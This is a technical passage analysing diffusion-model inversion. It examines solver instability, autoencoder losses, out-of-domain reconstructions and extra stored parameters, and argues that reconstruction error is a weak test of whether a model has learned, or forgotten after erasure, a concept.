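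Guidance is a separate source of error. *EDICT* (2022), which proposes an inversion method with added variables, reports that errors are fairly insignificant without a prompt, but that inverting to high noise levels with a prompt causes extreme distortion.

*Lipschitz Singularities in Diffusion Models* (2023) proves that, with common noise schedules, the rate at which the denoiser's output changes with the noise level t can grow without bound as the noise approaches zero. The uniqueness theorem needs a limit on how fast the output changes with z, rather than t, so this doesn't by itself make solutions merge. But it does make them hard to follow with finite steps, which may be one reason why the first steps of inversion are so inaccurate.

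### Good reconstructions from wrong latents

In their main experiment, Zeng and colleagues drew random latents, generated pictures from them, and then tried to recover the latents from the pictures. Every picture came from a known latent, so the experiment didn't test whether a latent exists. They used three models without prompts or autoencoders, one each for faces, bedrooms and churches.

| Method (faces) | Reconstruction error | Error in the latent |
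|---|---|---|
| Plain DDIM inversion | 0.029 | 0.80 |
| ReNoise | 0.00002 | 0.88 |
| Zeng and colleagues' method | 0.00002 | 0.24 |

All errors are mean squared errors. ReNoise reduced the reconstruction error more than a thousandfold compared with plain inversion, but its latents were slightly further from the true ones. A latent error of 0.88 is very large, because the true latents are standard Gaussian noise and guessing zero for every entry would give an error of about 1. The results were less extreme for bedrooms and churches, where ReNoise's latent errors were 0.15 and 0.38.

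This doesn't contradict the theorem. Two pictures that differ imperceptibly must have different latents, but those latents can be up to e^(LS) times as far apart as the pictures, a bound too large to matter in practice when the network is steep. The Gaussian model gives a simple example of this sensitivity, which mathematicians call ill-conditioning. If the data vary in some direction with a standard deviation of 0.001, latents that differ by 1 in that direction give pictures that differ by 0.001.

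A near-perfect reconstruction can come from a latent quite unlike the one the model used to make the picture. Zeng and colleagues generated faces from the point midway between this true latent and the one recovered by inversion. With ReNoise, the results differed from the originals by 1.30 on average, compared with 0.45 for plain inversion and 0.14 for their own method. Yet the latents ReNoise recovered reproduced the faces almost perfectly.

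### When small errors grow

Ill-conditioning can also turn small errors in the latent into large errors in the picture. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Instability in Diffusion ODEs*, argue that this explains many poor reconstructions. They call generation unstable at a latent z if some small change to z produces a larger change in the picture.

Their explanation starts from the fact that the map from latents to pictures has to preserve probability. Suppose that it stretches the space around z by an average factor m in each of n directions. Then

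mⁿ = γ(z) / p(x)

where γ(z) is the Gaussian density at the latent and p(x) is the density that the model assigns to the picture. Image models concentrate their probability in small, scattered regions. A picture that falls between these regions has a very low p(x), so the space around its latent must stretch a great deal, and any numerical error in the latent stretches with it.

A standard bound for Euler's method, which Zhang and colleagues use in their proof, gives a sense of how bad things can get. With time scaled to run from 0 to 1, the error after the whole run is at most

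(h · M / 2L) · (e^L − 1)

where h is the step size, M limits how sharply the solution bends, and L is now the Lipschitz constant of the equation's right-hand side. Halving the steps halves the bound. But e^L is about 148 when L is 5 and about 22,000 when L is 10, so an auditor may need far more steps than anyone would normally use. This is an upper limit, and the actual error may be much smaller.

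To test the idea, Zhang and colleagues inverted and regenerated 100 MS-COCO photographs of everyday scenes, with 500 steps each way. They used Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, two newer text-to-image systems based on an equivalent ODE. They estimated instability by slightly disturbing each recovered latent and measuring how much the picture changed. In every model tested, less stable pictures tended to have larger reconstruction errors. For the medium-sized Stable Diffusion 3.5, the fitted line rises from an error of about 0.04 at an instability of 200 to about 0.18 at 1,200. The pattern persisted when they replaced Euler's method with Heun's, a more accurate solver. For the large version, however, the fitted line starts at 0.18 at zero instability, which suggests that much of that model's error had other causes.

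Zhang and colleagues also prove that instability becomes almost certain as the number of pixels grows without limit. This is limited evidence about ordinary photographs because the proof assumes that any array of pixel values, including static, could be the picture to reconstruct, and that the number of training pictures stays fixed while the number of pixels grows. Their examples of failure are more persuasive. With 100 steps in each direction and an empty prompt, Stable Diffusion 3.5 visibly failed to reproduce several ordinary photographs from MS-COCO and Kodak's standard test set.

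### Better solvers, same network

Several remedies, including smaller steps and fixed-point iteration, reduce the error without storing anything beyond the noise latent. Fixed-point iteration can fail to converge when guidance is strong. Hong and colleagues instead search for the z_t whose DDIM step lands on the known z_(t−1), using gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a guess to reduce the remaining mismatch. If the search doesn't converge, they can make the adjustments smaller, which takes longer but works better with strong guidance.

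Some fast samplers reuse predictions from earlier steps. They are harder to invert because the inversion runs backward and hasn't yet reached the states those predictions came from. Hong and colleagues estimate the missing states by running plain inversion with smaller steps, then solve each of the sampler's steps as before.

Zeng and colleagues use gradient descent only for the step nearest the clean picture, where plain inversion is worst, and fixed-point iteration for the other steps. With 50 steps on the same graphics card, their method took 76 seconds per picture, compared with 32 seconds for ReNoise and 1.5 seconds for plain DDIM inversion.

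None of these remedies changes the model's weights. In Zeng and colleagues' test on faces, changing the solver reduced the reconstruction error from 0.029 to 0.00002 while the network stayed the same. The model had learned nothing more about these faces, so reconstruction error doesn't measure what a model has learned.

### Why a failure is weak evidence too

A failed reconstruction therefore doesn't show that a model lacks a concept. Zeng and colleagues' plain inversions reproduced the faces poorly even though the model had generated them. Stable Diffusion 3.5 failed to reconstruct photographs of the kind of everyday scene it can draw. An erasure method could also make reconstructions worse just by making the denoiser steeper, and an auditor might mistake the resulting numerical problems for forgetting.

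A failed reconstruction may still be informative. If Zhang and colleagues are right, unstable images tend to have low density under the model, and a model trained without any pictures of galaxies might well assign them low density. But low density for one photograph doesn't show that the model lacks the concept. A model that can generate churches of every kind can still assign low density to a particular photograph of one because of its film grain or an odd camera angle.

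Suppose, using invented numbers, that inversion fails on 10% of pictures when the model has the concept and on 20% when it doesn't. A failure then doubles the odds that the concept is absent, which raises an auditor's estimate of that probability from 50% to about 67%. The auditor should repeat the test with more steps and a better solver before giving the failure even that much weight. If inversion then reproduces the picture, the failure was numerical. If it doesn't, the auditor still needs to know how often the same procedure fails on pictures of things the model can generate.

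## Reconstructions of images unlike anything in the training data

If the theory is right, a diffusion model should be able to reconstruct images of things that weren't in its training data. *Discovery and Expansion of New Domains within Diffusion Models* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested this on a model trained only on images of dogs.

### A model trained only on dogs

Zhu and colleagues used an existing model trained on AFHQ-Dog, a small set of 256 × 256 pixel photographs of dogs' faces, without changing its weights. They ran DDIM inversion and then DDIM sampling on 1,000 test images from other domains, and on dogs for comparison. The other domains were human faces, churches, bedrooms, telescope images of galaxies, and simulated radiation fields, which are coloured maps of the light that interstellar dust emits. The mean absolute error is the average absolute difference between the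 original and reconstructed pixel values.

| Pictures | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Dogs | 0.073 |
| Human faces | 0.073 |
| Churches | 0.074 |
| Bedrooms | 0.072 |
| Galaxies | 0.067 |
| Simulated radiation fields | 0.077 |

The error doesn't rise as the pictures get stranger. Dogs, human faces, churches and bedrooms have nearly the same error, and galaxies, which look nothing like dogs, have the lowest. Smoothness is a likelier explanation for the galaxies' low error than familiarity, which would require the model to be more familiar with galaxies than with dogs. A galaxy on a dark sky contains large smooth areas, which are easy to reproduce, while the radiation fields are full of filaments and bubbles.

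The dog model certainly lacks the concept "church", yet on average it reconstructs churches about as well as dogs. Similar averages don't guarantee that the same share of church and dog pictures would pass a given quality threshold, but they make a large difference unlikely. The likelihood ratio for a successful reconstruction is therefore probably close to 1.

The errors are not small. Zhu and colleagues don't state the scale of the pixel values. If it runs from 0 to 1, an error of 0.073 means a PSNR of at most about 23 dB, and if it runs from −1 to 1, at most about 29 dB. Unfamiliarity can't be the cause, since dogs have the same error. Most of the error probably comes from the solver, since they used only 60 steps in their generation experiments. Solver error of this size could hide a small effect of familiarity. Repeating the test with 1,000 steps could reveal a gap between dogs and churches.

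This model makes a cleaner test than Stable Diffusion would. It works directly on pixels, so no autoencoder trained on other pictures can help with the reconstruction. It takes no prompt, and the inversion stores only the noise latent, which has 256 × 256 × 3 = 196,608 numbers, as many as the picture. We also know roughly what is in the training data. A photograph of a dog may include part of a sofa or an owner's hand, but it won't include a galaxy. We couldn't confidently rule out galaxies if the model had been trained on billions of pictures from the web.

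### Reconstructing galaxies without being able to draw them

When the dog model samples from ordinary random noise, it draws dogs. Zhu and colleagues wanted it to draw new pictures from the other domains, again without retraining it. They inverted 1,000 examples from a domain, fitted a Gaussian to the resulting latents, and drew a new latent from this Gaussian. They then moved part of the way from a real example's latent towards the new one, and threw out the candidates, about 84% of them, whose distances and angles to the known latents were unusual.

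Astrophysicists rated the results on a scale from 1 to 5. The galaxies scored 2.88 on average and the radiation fields 1.52. A rival method that retrained the model scored lower, at 1.84 and 1.35, but 1.52 is still close to the bottom of the scale. Although the dog model had reconstructed existing radiation fields almost as closely as it reconstructed dogs, the method rarely produced a convincing new one, even when it started from the latents of 1,000 radiation fields. In some attempts at human faces, the sampler drifted back to the domain the model was trained on.

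Zhu and colleagues nevertheless describe the reconstructions as showing "sufficient representation abilities", and the phrase also appears in the abstract of a later version, *A Sampling-Based Domain Generalization Study with Diffusion Generative Models*. They showed only that, for each galaxy, some latent leads the dog model to a fairly close copy. They attribute this partly to the trained model being "a good mapping approximator". But good training isn't necessary for the result, because a denoiser that always outputs zero reconstructs every picture exactly.

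This use of "representation" is older than diffusion inversion. In *Invertible generative models for inverse problems*, Asim, Daniels and colleagues (2019) use "representation error" for the error that arises when a picture is not in or near the set of pictures a generator can output. By that definition, an invertible network has no representation error, whatever its training data. Asim and colleagues count this as an advantage, and it is one for their purpose of recovering pictures from incomplete or noisy measurements. In medical imaging, for example, the picture may contain a pathology that the training pictures lacked, and a generator that could output only familiar anatomy would be a poor tool for finding it. But because an invertible network can reconstruct any picture, a successful reconstruction is little help to an auditor who wants to know whether the model has a particular concept.

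### Sketches, doodles and simple shapes

Ramachandran, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Generalization of Pretrained Diffusion Models on Out-of-Distribution Data*, ran a similar test on three diffusion models trained on FFHQ, a collection of human faces. For comparison, they also inverted three generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older kind of image generator. The test images were ImageNet photographs of objects and animals, sketches of ImageNet subjects, simple computer-drawn shapes and hand-drawn doodles. The numbers are PSNR in decibels.

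| Model and training data | ImageNet | Sketches | Shapes | Doodles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion: DAE (faces) | 32.1 | 31.8 | 32.1 | 32.0 |
| Diffusion: D2C (faces) | 31.7 | 30.8 | 32.0 | 31.9 |
| Diffusion: LDM (faces) | 31.8 | 31.0 | 31.7 | 32.0 |
| GAN: SPHInX (faces) | 27.6 | 21.8 | 27.7 | 23.1 |
| GAN: StyleGAN-XL (ImageNet) | 26.8 | 20.9 | 24.9 | 22.7 |
| GAN: BigGAN (ImageNet) | 23.4 | 19.6 | 24.7 | 22.2 |

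They used the proxy A-distance to measure how far each collection was from the training faces. It is larger when a classifier can more easily tell two collections apart. A second set of human faces scored 1.39, ImageNet 1.98, and the sketches and doodles 2.28. The usual definition has a maximum of 2, so these values are safest to treat as a ranking. The sketches and doodles were further from the training faces than the ImageNet photographs, yet the diffusion models' PSNR differed by less than 0.2 dB between the two.

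The ImageNet results are an even bigger problem for using reconstruction to measure knowledge. StyleGAN-XL and BigGAN learned from ImageNet and can generate its subjects, but the three diffusion models, which learned only from faces, reconstructed ImageNet photographs 5 to 9 dB better. Ranking all six models by PSNR would put every model trained on faces ahead of the two trained on ImageNet.

These results are harder to interpret than Zhu and colleagues' because all three diffusion models rely on an additional network. D2C and LDM use pretrained autoencoders, and DAE has an encoder that summarises the picture for the denoiser. Ramachandran and colleagues report no PSNR for faces, so we can't tell how much better the models reconstruct pictures like those in their training data.

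Ramachandran and colleagues see the result as a strength of diffusion latent spaces and attribute it to the absence of "prior holes", regions where the sampler often draws latents but inverted pictures rarely land. They argue that diffusion models have none because the noising process turns any picture into standard Gaussian noise. That is true when the process adds fresh random noise, but deterministic inversion adds none, and in the earlier Gaussian example it sent an extreme value to an equally extreme latent. *Training-Free Sketch-Guided Diffusion with Latent Optimization* (2024) also reports that the latents of inverted sketches have a "noticeable bias" away from the standard normal distribution. Even if the argument held, it would hold for a model trained on any data, so it couldn't show that a model had learned anything about doodles.

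### Random noise as the picture

In *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks*, Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues (2020) tried to reconstruct static, which is about as unlike a photograph as an image can be. They used two normalizing flows, Glow and Residual Flow, both trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. For each kind of image other than these photographs, they passed 10,000 examples through the networks and back. Normalizing flows are not diffusion models, so the evidence is indirect, but they belong to the same broader family as the probability-flow ODE.

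| Pictures | Residual Flow: mean error | Glow: share with infinite error |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.029 | 0% |
| House numbers | 0.073 | 0% |
| Tiny ImageNet photographs | 0.035 | 38.9% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.0072 | 100% |
| Random two-valued pixels | 0.0019 | 100% |

Residual Flow reconstructed images of random two-valued pixels with about one-fifteenth of the error it had on CIFAR-10 photographs. Glow failed on every noise image. Both models had the same training data, so the difference must come from how they compute.

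A layer in Glow uses half of its input to compute a scale factor and a shift, then applies these to the other half. Reversing the layer means subtracting the shift and dividing by the factor. If the factor is close to zero, the division magnifies rounding errors, and over many layers the result can overflow. Residual Flow keeps the slope of each layer within a fixed limit, so this can't happen.

Training plays some part in Glow's failures. The loss discourages factors near zero only on the training pictures, so the network is more stable on those than on others. Such failures don't reliably detect unfamiliar pictures, because Glow failed on more than a third of the Tiny ImageNet photographs, which resemble CIFAR-10 in subject, and on none of the house numbers, which don't.

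The evidence described so far is incomplete for large text-to-image models. Ramachandran and colleagues expect their findings to apply to Stable Diffusion but didn't test it. Zhang and colleagues inverted Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, but used photographs of everyday scenes, which those models can generate. Rusanovsky and colleagues only partly reconstructed their scrambled church. A direct test would need pictures that are certainly absent from training data covering much of the web, and synthetic patterns or static may be the only safe choice.

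### Generators that cannot reach every picture

Saying that an image is reachable means more for a GAN than for a diffusion model. StyleGAN, for example, turns 512 numbers into a 1024 × 1024 picture, which has more than three million colour values. As the 512 numbers vary, the output covers only a thin surface in the space of all possible pictures, and most pictures are far from it. Training narrows the range further. In Asim and colleagues' tests, a GAN trained on celebrity faces reconstructed a man without his glasses and beard, because both were rare in the training set.

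In *Image2StyleGAN*, Abdal, Qin and Wonka (2019) investigated which pictures a StyleGAN trained on human faces could reproduce. They used gradient descent to search for the input whose output best matched each picture, both in its pixels and in the features an image classifier detects. Searching for a single set of 512 numbers didn't give reasonable results, so they searched for a separate set for each of the network's 18 layers, or 9,216 numbers in all. The face model could then reproduce cats, dogs, cars and paintings fairly well.

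The remaining mismatch did depend on the subject. In Abdal and colleagues' units, it was 0.31 for faces, 0.75 for cats, 0.92 for dogs, 1.39 for cars and 3.53 for paintings. They used only five pictures of each kind, but an elevenfold difference is hard to ignore, and the results for the dog model show nothing like it. Reconstruction error in a GAN can therefore be some evidence of how familiar a subject is to the model.

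The mismatch between a picture and its reconstruction is still a poor measure of whether the model has a concept. Moving a face 140 pixels to the right raised the mismatch to 0.78, slightly more than for a cat, though the picture was still a face. StyleGANs trained on cars or cats also gave poorer reconstructions than the face model, which Abdal and colleagues attribute to the lower quality of their training pictures. The learned weights did matter, since a network with random weights reconstructed the pictures badly. But the face model had not been trained to generate cars, so it must have reconstructed them using a general ability to produce edges, colours and textures.

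When Abdal and colleagues blended the latents of two pictures from different classes, outlines of human faces appeared in the intermediate images. They suspect that even when the network reconstructs a car, its early layers produce something like a face and its later layers draw the car over it. They concluded that any type of image can be embedded, but that "only the embedding of faces is semantically meaningful".

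The enlarged latent space contains 18 times as many numbers as the original, but that is still about one for every 340 colour values in the picture. The dog diffusion model's latent contains one number for every colour value. When a latent can carry more of the picture, the generator has to supply less of it, so a good reconstruction is weaker evidence of what the generator has learned.

### Where familiarity can still show

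Some results suggest that the error from diffusion inversion carries some information. *DIRE for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* (2023) reports that a pretrained diffusion model reconstructs images made by diffusion models more closely than real ones, and uses the difference to detect fakes. This is compatible with the results for the dog model, since the dogs and the galaxies in that test were both real data. Generated pictures may be easier to reconstruct, whatever they depict, because they lack the fine grain of a camera image. The error could therefore distinguish generated pictures from photographs without distinguishing churches from dogs.

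*Accelerating Diffusion Models for Inverse Problems through Shortcut Sampling* (2023), which aims to restore low-quality pictures, found that DDIM inversion gives "faithful but unrealistic results" because it preserves most of the information in the input, including the damage. If inversion drew heavily on what the model has learned about the subject, one would expect a damaged picture to come back improved.

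A picture's resemblance to the training data matters more when the network gets only partial information about the picture. Asim and colleagues gave an invertible network trained on celebrity faces fewer measurements than the picture had pixels, so many different pictures fitted the measurements and the network had to select one. It recovered celebrity faces better than faces with features that were rare in its training set, such as beards, glasses and darker skin. With plenty of measurements, it recovered those faces well too.

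## How much of the reconstruction the autoencoder supplies

The dog model works directly on pixels, so an autoencoder can't explain how it reconstructs galaxies. But Rusanovsky and colleagues ran their erasure audit on versions of Stable Diffusion, which does have an autoencoder. In such a system, the autoencoder can return a recognisable copy of a picture without the denoiser.

### From 786,432 numbers to 16,384

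Stable Diffusion's autoencoder is a variational autoencoder (VAE). A 512 × 512 image has three colour values per pixel, or 786,432 numbers. The encoder turns these into a 64 × 64 grid with four latent values (called channels) at each position, or 16,384 numbers, which is 48 times fewer. The saving in storage is smaller because a colour value takes 8 bits and a latent value usually takes 16 or 32.

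Each position in the grid corresponds to a patch of 8 × 8 pixels, so four numbers replace 192. The decoder turns them back into pixels using the neighbouring positions and what it learned about edges and textures in its own training. After that training, developers freeze the autoencoder and train the denoiser on its latents. *SDXL* (2023), the technical report on a later version of Stable Diffusion, attributes most of the semantic composition to the diffusion model and notes that a better autoencoder improves fine local detail.

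If the inversion is perfect, sampling returns the autoencoder latent z_0 unchanged. The output is then

v = D(E(x))

where x is the original picture, E the encoder and D the decoder. One can compute v without running the denoiser at all. A denoiser that always outputs zero also returns z_0 exactly. With Stable Diffusion's autoencoder attached, it would therefore reconstruct a church as well as a perfect inversion of the trained model.

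### What encoding and decoding alone returns

*SDXL* reports autoencoder PSNRs of 23.4 dB for Stable Diffusion 1.x, 24.5 dB for 2.x and 24.7 dB for SDXL on 256 × 256 pixel MS-COCO photographs. These values correspond to a typical error of 6 or 7% of the brightness range.

Newer autoencoders use more numbers to encode each image and reconstruct it more closely. The table combines results for ImageNet photographs at 256 × 256 pixels from *Improving Reconstruction of Representation Autoencoder* (2026), *LoopVAE* (2026) and *Qwen-Image-VAE-2.0 Technical Report* (2026).

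| Autoencoder | Numbers for a 512 × 512 picture | Reduction | PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, 4 channels | 16,384 | 48-fold | 25.7 |
| Stable Diffusion 3, 16 channels | 65,536 | 12-fold | 31.3 |
| FLUX.1, 16 channels | 65,536 | 12-fold | 31.0 to 32.8 |
| FLUX.2, 128 channels on a coarser grid | 131,072 | 6-fold | 34.3 |

FLUX.1 has a range because sources report different values for the same autoencoder. They also disagree about the original Stable Diffusion autoencoder on MS-COCO. *Improving Reconstruction of Representation Autoencoder* reports 25.4 dB instead of 23.4 dB. An auditor should therefore measure this baseline on the audit's own pictures rather than take it from a paper.

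Pictures unlike everyday photographs often do better. *Adapting Pretrained Vision-Language Foundational Models to Medical Imaging Domains* (2022) put 1,000 chest X-rays through the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and got an average PSNR of 35.1 dB. In a visual check of 100 reconstructions, none had lost its diagnostic value. But some information was lost, because a classifier's score for detecting lung lesions fell from 0.766 to 0.728 (where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). In *SD-FSMIS* (2026), Stable Diffusion's autoencoder reached 34.2 dB on abdominal MRI scans, 27.5 dB on CT scans, and about 32 dB on segmentation masks, which are flat shapes that mark where an organ lies. The X-rays may have done better partly because they were larger than the MS-COCO photographs, but smoothness is also a likely reason, as it was for the galaxies.

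Satellite data are harder to reproduce. *FlowEO* (2025) found that further training of Stable Diffusion's autoencoder cut the error on radar images from 3.76 to 0.058, so the original version must have reproduced them very badly. Ordinary colour satellite images didn't need this training, and it sometimes made their reconstructions slightly worse. *EarthGen* (2024), however, reports that a pretrained autoencoder handled satellite imagery poorly, especially at low zoom. In *How to use score-based diffusion in earth system science* (2025), only one of eight ready-made autoencoders tested on weather-satellite data had an error below 1 kelvin. An autoencoder trained on everyday pictures should therefore reproduce churches, parachutes and paintings well, but not every kind of data.

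The reconstructions in the audit by Rusanovsky and colleagues reached 25 dB or more, and Stable Diffusion's autoencoder alone gets roughly that on ordinary photographs. The two figures come from different pictures, so one can't subtract one from the other. But erasure methods change the denoiser or the way it receives the prompt, not the autoencoder, so the original model and the nine erased versions all used the same encoder and decoder.

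### Small print and small faces

The autoencoder keeps only four numbers for each patch of 8 × 8 pixels, so fine detail suffers first. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *TokBench* on 6,000 pictures containing 76,126 words. They encoded and decoded each picture, cut out the words and gave them to a text-recognition program. They had already removed words that the program misread in the originals, and they counted a word only if the program read it exactly, including capitals. As a baseline, they shrank the pictures to the test size and enlarged them again without using an autoencoder. These are the results at 512 × 512 pixels.

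| Processing | All words read correctly | Small words | PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resizing only | 96.5% | 92.5% | 29.8 |
| SDXL autoencoder (4 channels) | 56.9% | 16.5% | 24.7 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 (16 channels) | 81.8% | 56.6% | 26.6 |
| FLUX.1 (16 channels) | 87.6% | 70.3% | 27.3 |

The SDXL autoencoder makes most small words unreadable. FLUX.1's keeps more than four times as many readable, though its PSNR is only 2.6 dB higher, so PSNR is a poor indicator of such losses. The autoencoders also alter faces. Wu and colleagues used a face-recognition network to compare original faces with their reconstructions at 256 × 256 pixels, where identical faces would score 1. The faces scored 0.93 after resizing alone, 0.76 with FLUX.1 and 0.42 with SDXL.

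Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a private person has been erased from a model, and inverts a group photograph in which that person's face is small. If the reconstruction shows someone else's face, the auditor may conclude that the erasure worked, even though the autoencoder had already lost the likeness before inversion began.

Wu and colleagues also tested how much the autoencoder's familiarity with text matters. They trained two autoencoders of an older type on ImageNet, one with patches 16 pixels wide and the other with patches 8 pixels wide, then trained both designs again with 230,000 extra pictures full of text. The extra pictures raised the share of readable words from 3.0% to 3.9% for the larger patches and from 26.0% to 27.5% for the smaller ones, so halving the patch width had a far greater effect than adding more text to the training data.

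### Separating the autoencoder from the sampler

The autoencoder therefore makes the test harder to interpret, because it can lose detail that the denoiser would have handled well and can also supply detail that is wrongly attributed to the denoiser. For example, convincing brickwork in a reconstructed church comes from the decoder working on a latent that the encoder made from a photograph of that brickwork.

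The remedy is to compare the inverted and regenerated picture, y, with v as well as with x. The total error splits into two parts:

x − y = (x − v) + (v − y)

The output's error comes partly from the autoencoder and partly from inversion and sampling. If the two errors are uncorrelated, their mean squared errors add. An autoencoder with a PSNR of 25 dB has a mean squared error of 0.0032 for pixel values from 0 to 1. If inversion and sampling add 0.001, the output scores 23.8 dB against the original. Cutting that added error to a tenth raises the score only to 24.9 dB, but it raises the PSNR against the autoencoder's own reconstruction from 30 to 40 dB.

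Comparisons between systems can mislead for the same reason. With a FLUX.2-like autoencoder at 34.3 dB, the same inversion error of 0.001 would give 28.6 dB against the original, almost 5 dB better than with the first autoencoder.

The autoencoder's share of the error also depends on how well the inversion went. *Prompt Tuning Inversion for Text-Driven Image Editing Using Diffusion Models* (Dong, Xue et al., 2023) reports a PSNR of 21.4 dB for plain DDIM inversion with Stable Diffusion when no prompt was used, and 13.6 dB when inversion used no prompt but sampling used strong guidance. If the autoencoder alone would have scored 25 dB on the same pictures, it accounts for about 43% of the squared error in the first case and only 7% in the second.

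Some papers on inversion already report this baseline. *Lightning-Fast Image Inversion and Editing for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023) inverted 5,000 MS-COCO photographs and plotted the autoencoder's own PSNR as a line, and its best results came close to that line. The line is a practical limit rather than a strict one because, as Do, Lee and Kim (2026) point out in *ReFlowSET*, some latent other than z_0 may decode to a picture closer to the original. Standard inversion aims to return to z_0, so it doesn't search for a better latent.

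An auditor should report how close the inversion reconstruction y is to the original image x, how close the autoencoder-only reconstruction v is to x, and how close y is to v. Comparing y with v removes most of the autoencoder's influence, and comparing the latents before decoding removes the decoder's influence completely. Even then, a close match mainly shows that the solver was accurate.

### Detecting generated pictures without the denoiser

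Work on detecting generated pictures gives independent evidence of what affects reconstruction error. *AEROBLADE* (Ricker, Lukovnikov and Fischer, 2024) encodes and decodes each picture and measures how much it changes using LPIPS, which compares the features that an image classifier detects in two pictures. It does this with the autoencoders from three image generators, Stable Diffusion 1, Stable Diffusion 2 and Kandinsky 2.1. It then takes the smallest of the three errors and classifies the picture as generated if that error is small.

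Ricker and colleagues tested their method on 1,000 real pictures and 1,000 from each of seven generators. With the threshold set to flag 5% of real pictures by mistake, it detected between 96% and 99.9% of the generated ones, depending on the generator. The method requires no training and never runs a denoiser. They explain that a generated picture came from a decoder, so it is already among the pictures a decoder can produce, while the autoencoder has to change a photograph into the nearest such picture.

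They then added diffusion inversion, using a 50-step schedule and regenerating the picture from different depths. Inverting one or two steps made almost no difference, and inverting further made detection worse. For detection, the autoencoder's error was more informative than the whole system's error.

For real images, the autoencoder's error rose with complexity, estimated from compressed file size. Plain areas were reconstructed more accurately than intricate ones. Rusanovsky and colleagues' reconstructions had the same pattern, which the autoencoder would produce regardless of what had been erased from the denoiser.

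Ricker and colleagues also re-examined DIRE, the detector that relies on full diffusion inversion. DIRE trains a classifier on maps of the difference between each picture and its reconstruction. In the data released with it, the maps for real pictures were saved as JPEG, which loses some detail, and those for generated pictures as PNG, which loses none. When Ricker and colleagues converted the generated pictures' maps to JPEG as well, the accuracy of the released classifiers fell from nearly 100% to about 50%, no better than guessing. In a second test, they took 1,000 maps of generated pictures, saved half as JPEG and labelled that half "real". A classifier separated the two halves with 99.9% accuracy.

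DIRE's success is therefore poor evidence that diffusion models reconstruct generated pictures more closely than real ones. The difference may still exist, but the classifiers were responding to the file format. The autoencoder can't explain this result, because DIRE's reconstructions came from a model that works directly on pixels.

### The exact decoder, and blur

Pandey (2026), in *Déjà VAE*, found that at a threshold meant to flag 5% of real photographs as generated, AEROBLADE flagged 48% of slightly blurred ones, because blurred photographs, like generated images, are easy to reconstruct. PSNR had the same weakness. When Pandey blurred real photographs until they had lost as much detail as an autoencoder copy, a random blurred photograph reconstructed better than a random sharp one about 98% of the time.

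Pandey then used a measure less easily skewed by blur: how much an image-recognition network's internal description of a picture changes after encoding and decoding. With the decoder that had produced them, this measure detected 99% of pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4. With the same encoder but a fine-tuned version of that decoder, it detected 26%. For SDXL, it detected 7% with one published version of the autoencoder and 100% with another whose weights were only slightly different. Pandey found the second version only after the first had failed, but such a large gap is unlikely to be chance. The low error comes from the match with a particular decoder, and can occur whatever the picture shows.

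Suppose an auditor takes the test pictures of churches from the original Stable Diffusion, but uses photographs of things the model never learned as the comparison pictures. The decoder alone would give the churches an advantage in reconstruction, which the auditor might mistake for surviving knowledge of churches. To avoid this, both sets should come from the same kind of source and have similar sharpness and file compression.

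## Inversion methods that store the image in extra parameters

Even after accounting for the autoencoder's contribution, the denoiser may contribute little to a close reconstruction. Some inversion methods store other numbers besides the noise latent, either fitted to the image or computed from it, and feed them to the sampler when it regenerates the image. Any number that depends on the image and reaches the sampler can carry part of the image.

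A polynomial with ten adjustable coefficients can pass exactly through any ten points, so a perfect fit is no evidence that it describes the process behind them. Inversion methods that store the image in extra parameters have the same problem. In Stable Diffusion, the sampler has to produce an autoencoder latent of 16,384 numbers, and the noise latent already has that many. If a method also stored the difference between the sampler's output and the correct autoencoder latent, those 16,384 extra numbers would let it reproduce any picture from any noise latent, using any denoiser.

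### Null-text inversion

Editors use null-text inversion to repair a reconstruction that strong guidance has spoiled. The method, described in *Null-text Inversion for Editing Real Images using Guided Diffusion Models* (Mokady, Hertz and colleagues, 2023), changes the encoding of the empty prompt. Stable Diffusion encodes every prompt, even an empty one, as 77 vectors of 768 numbers, one vector for each token (a word, part of a word or filler).

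1. Run plain DDIM inversion with the picture's caption and no extra guidance, and record the array at every noise level.
2. Start sampling from the recovered noise latent with strong guidance.
3. At each step, adjust the encoding of the empty prompt by gradient descent until the sampler lands as close as possible to the recorded array.
4. Continue from where the sampler landed, using the fitted encoding as the first guess for the next step.
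5. Keep the noise latent and the fitted encodings for all the steps.

With 50 steps, the fitted encodings contain 50 × 77 × 768 = 2,956,800 numbers, about 180 times as many as the noise latent and nearly four times as many as the 786,432 colour values in the picture. At 16 bits each, they take up 5.9 megabytes, compared with 0.8 for the uncompressed picture. Each step has 59,136 adjustable numbers to match 16,384 values.

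On 100 MS-COCO photographs, Mokady and colleagues came close to the autoencoder's PSNR after adjusting the empty prompt's encoding for ten rounds per step. They also came close when they gave each photograph a random caption from the dataset. *Stylistic Attribute Control in Latent Diffusion Models* (2026) uses a similar approach. It stores a noise latent together with a fitted encoding for each step, but fits the encoding of a style setting instead of the empty prompt.

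### A noise map for every step

In the original, random sampler of Ho and colleagues, each step has the form

z_(t−1) = μ_t(z_t) + σ_t · n_t

where μ_t(z_t) is the point to which the denoiser's prediction leads, n_t is a fresh array of Gaussian noise called a noise map, and σ_t sets the strength of that noise. Huberman-Spiegelglas, Kulikov and Michaeli (2023), in *An Edit Friendly DDPM Noise Space*, solve for the noise maps instead of drawing them at random:

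n_t = (z_(t−1) − μ_t(z_t)) / σ_t

One method first mixes the image with independent noise at every noise level, then computes the map that leads from each noisy version to the next. Running the sampler with these maps reproduces the image up to rounding error. With very strong guidance, rounding error alone could lower the PSNR below 17 dB. The method corrects for this by recomputing each noisy version from its map before moving on, so the next map absorbs the error.

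Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues note that the formula works for any sequence of arrays that starts with the picture. If the middle of the sequence were filled with photographs of dogs, the map at the step where the dogs end would contain the difference between a dog and the church, and the sampler would still return the church. The denoiser doesn't have to be smooth, let alone trained, because each map corrects the prediction's error.

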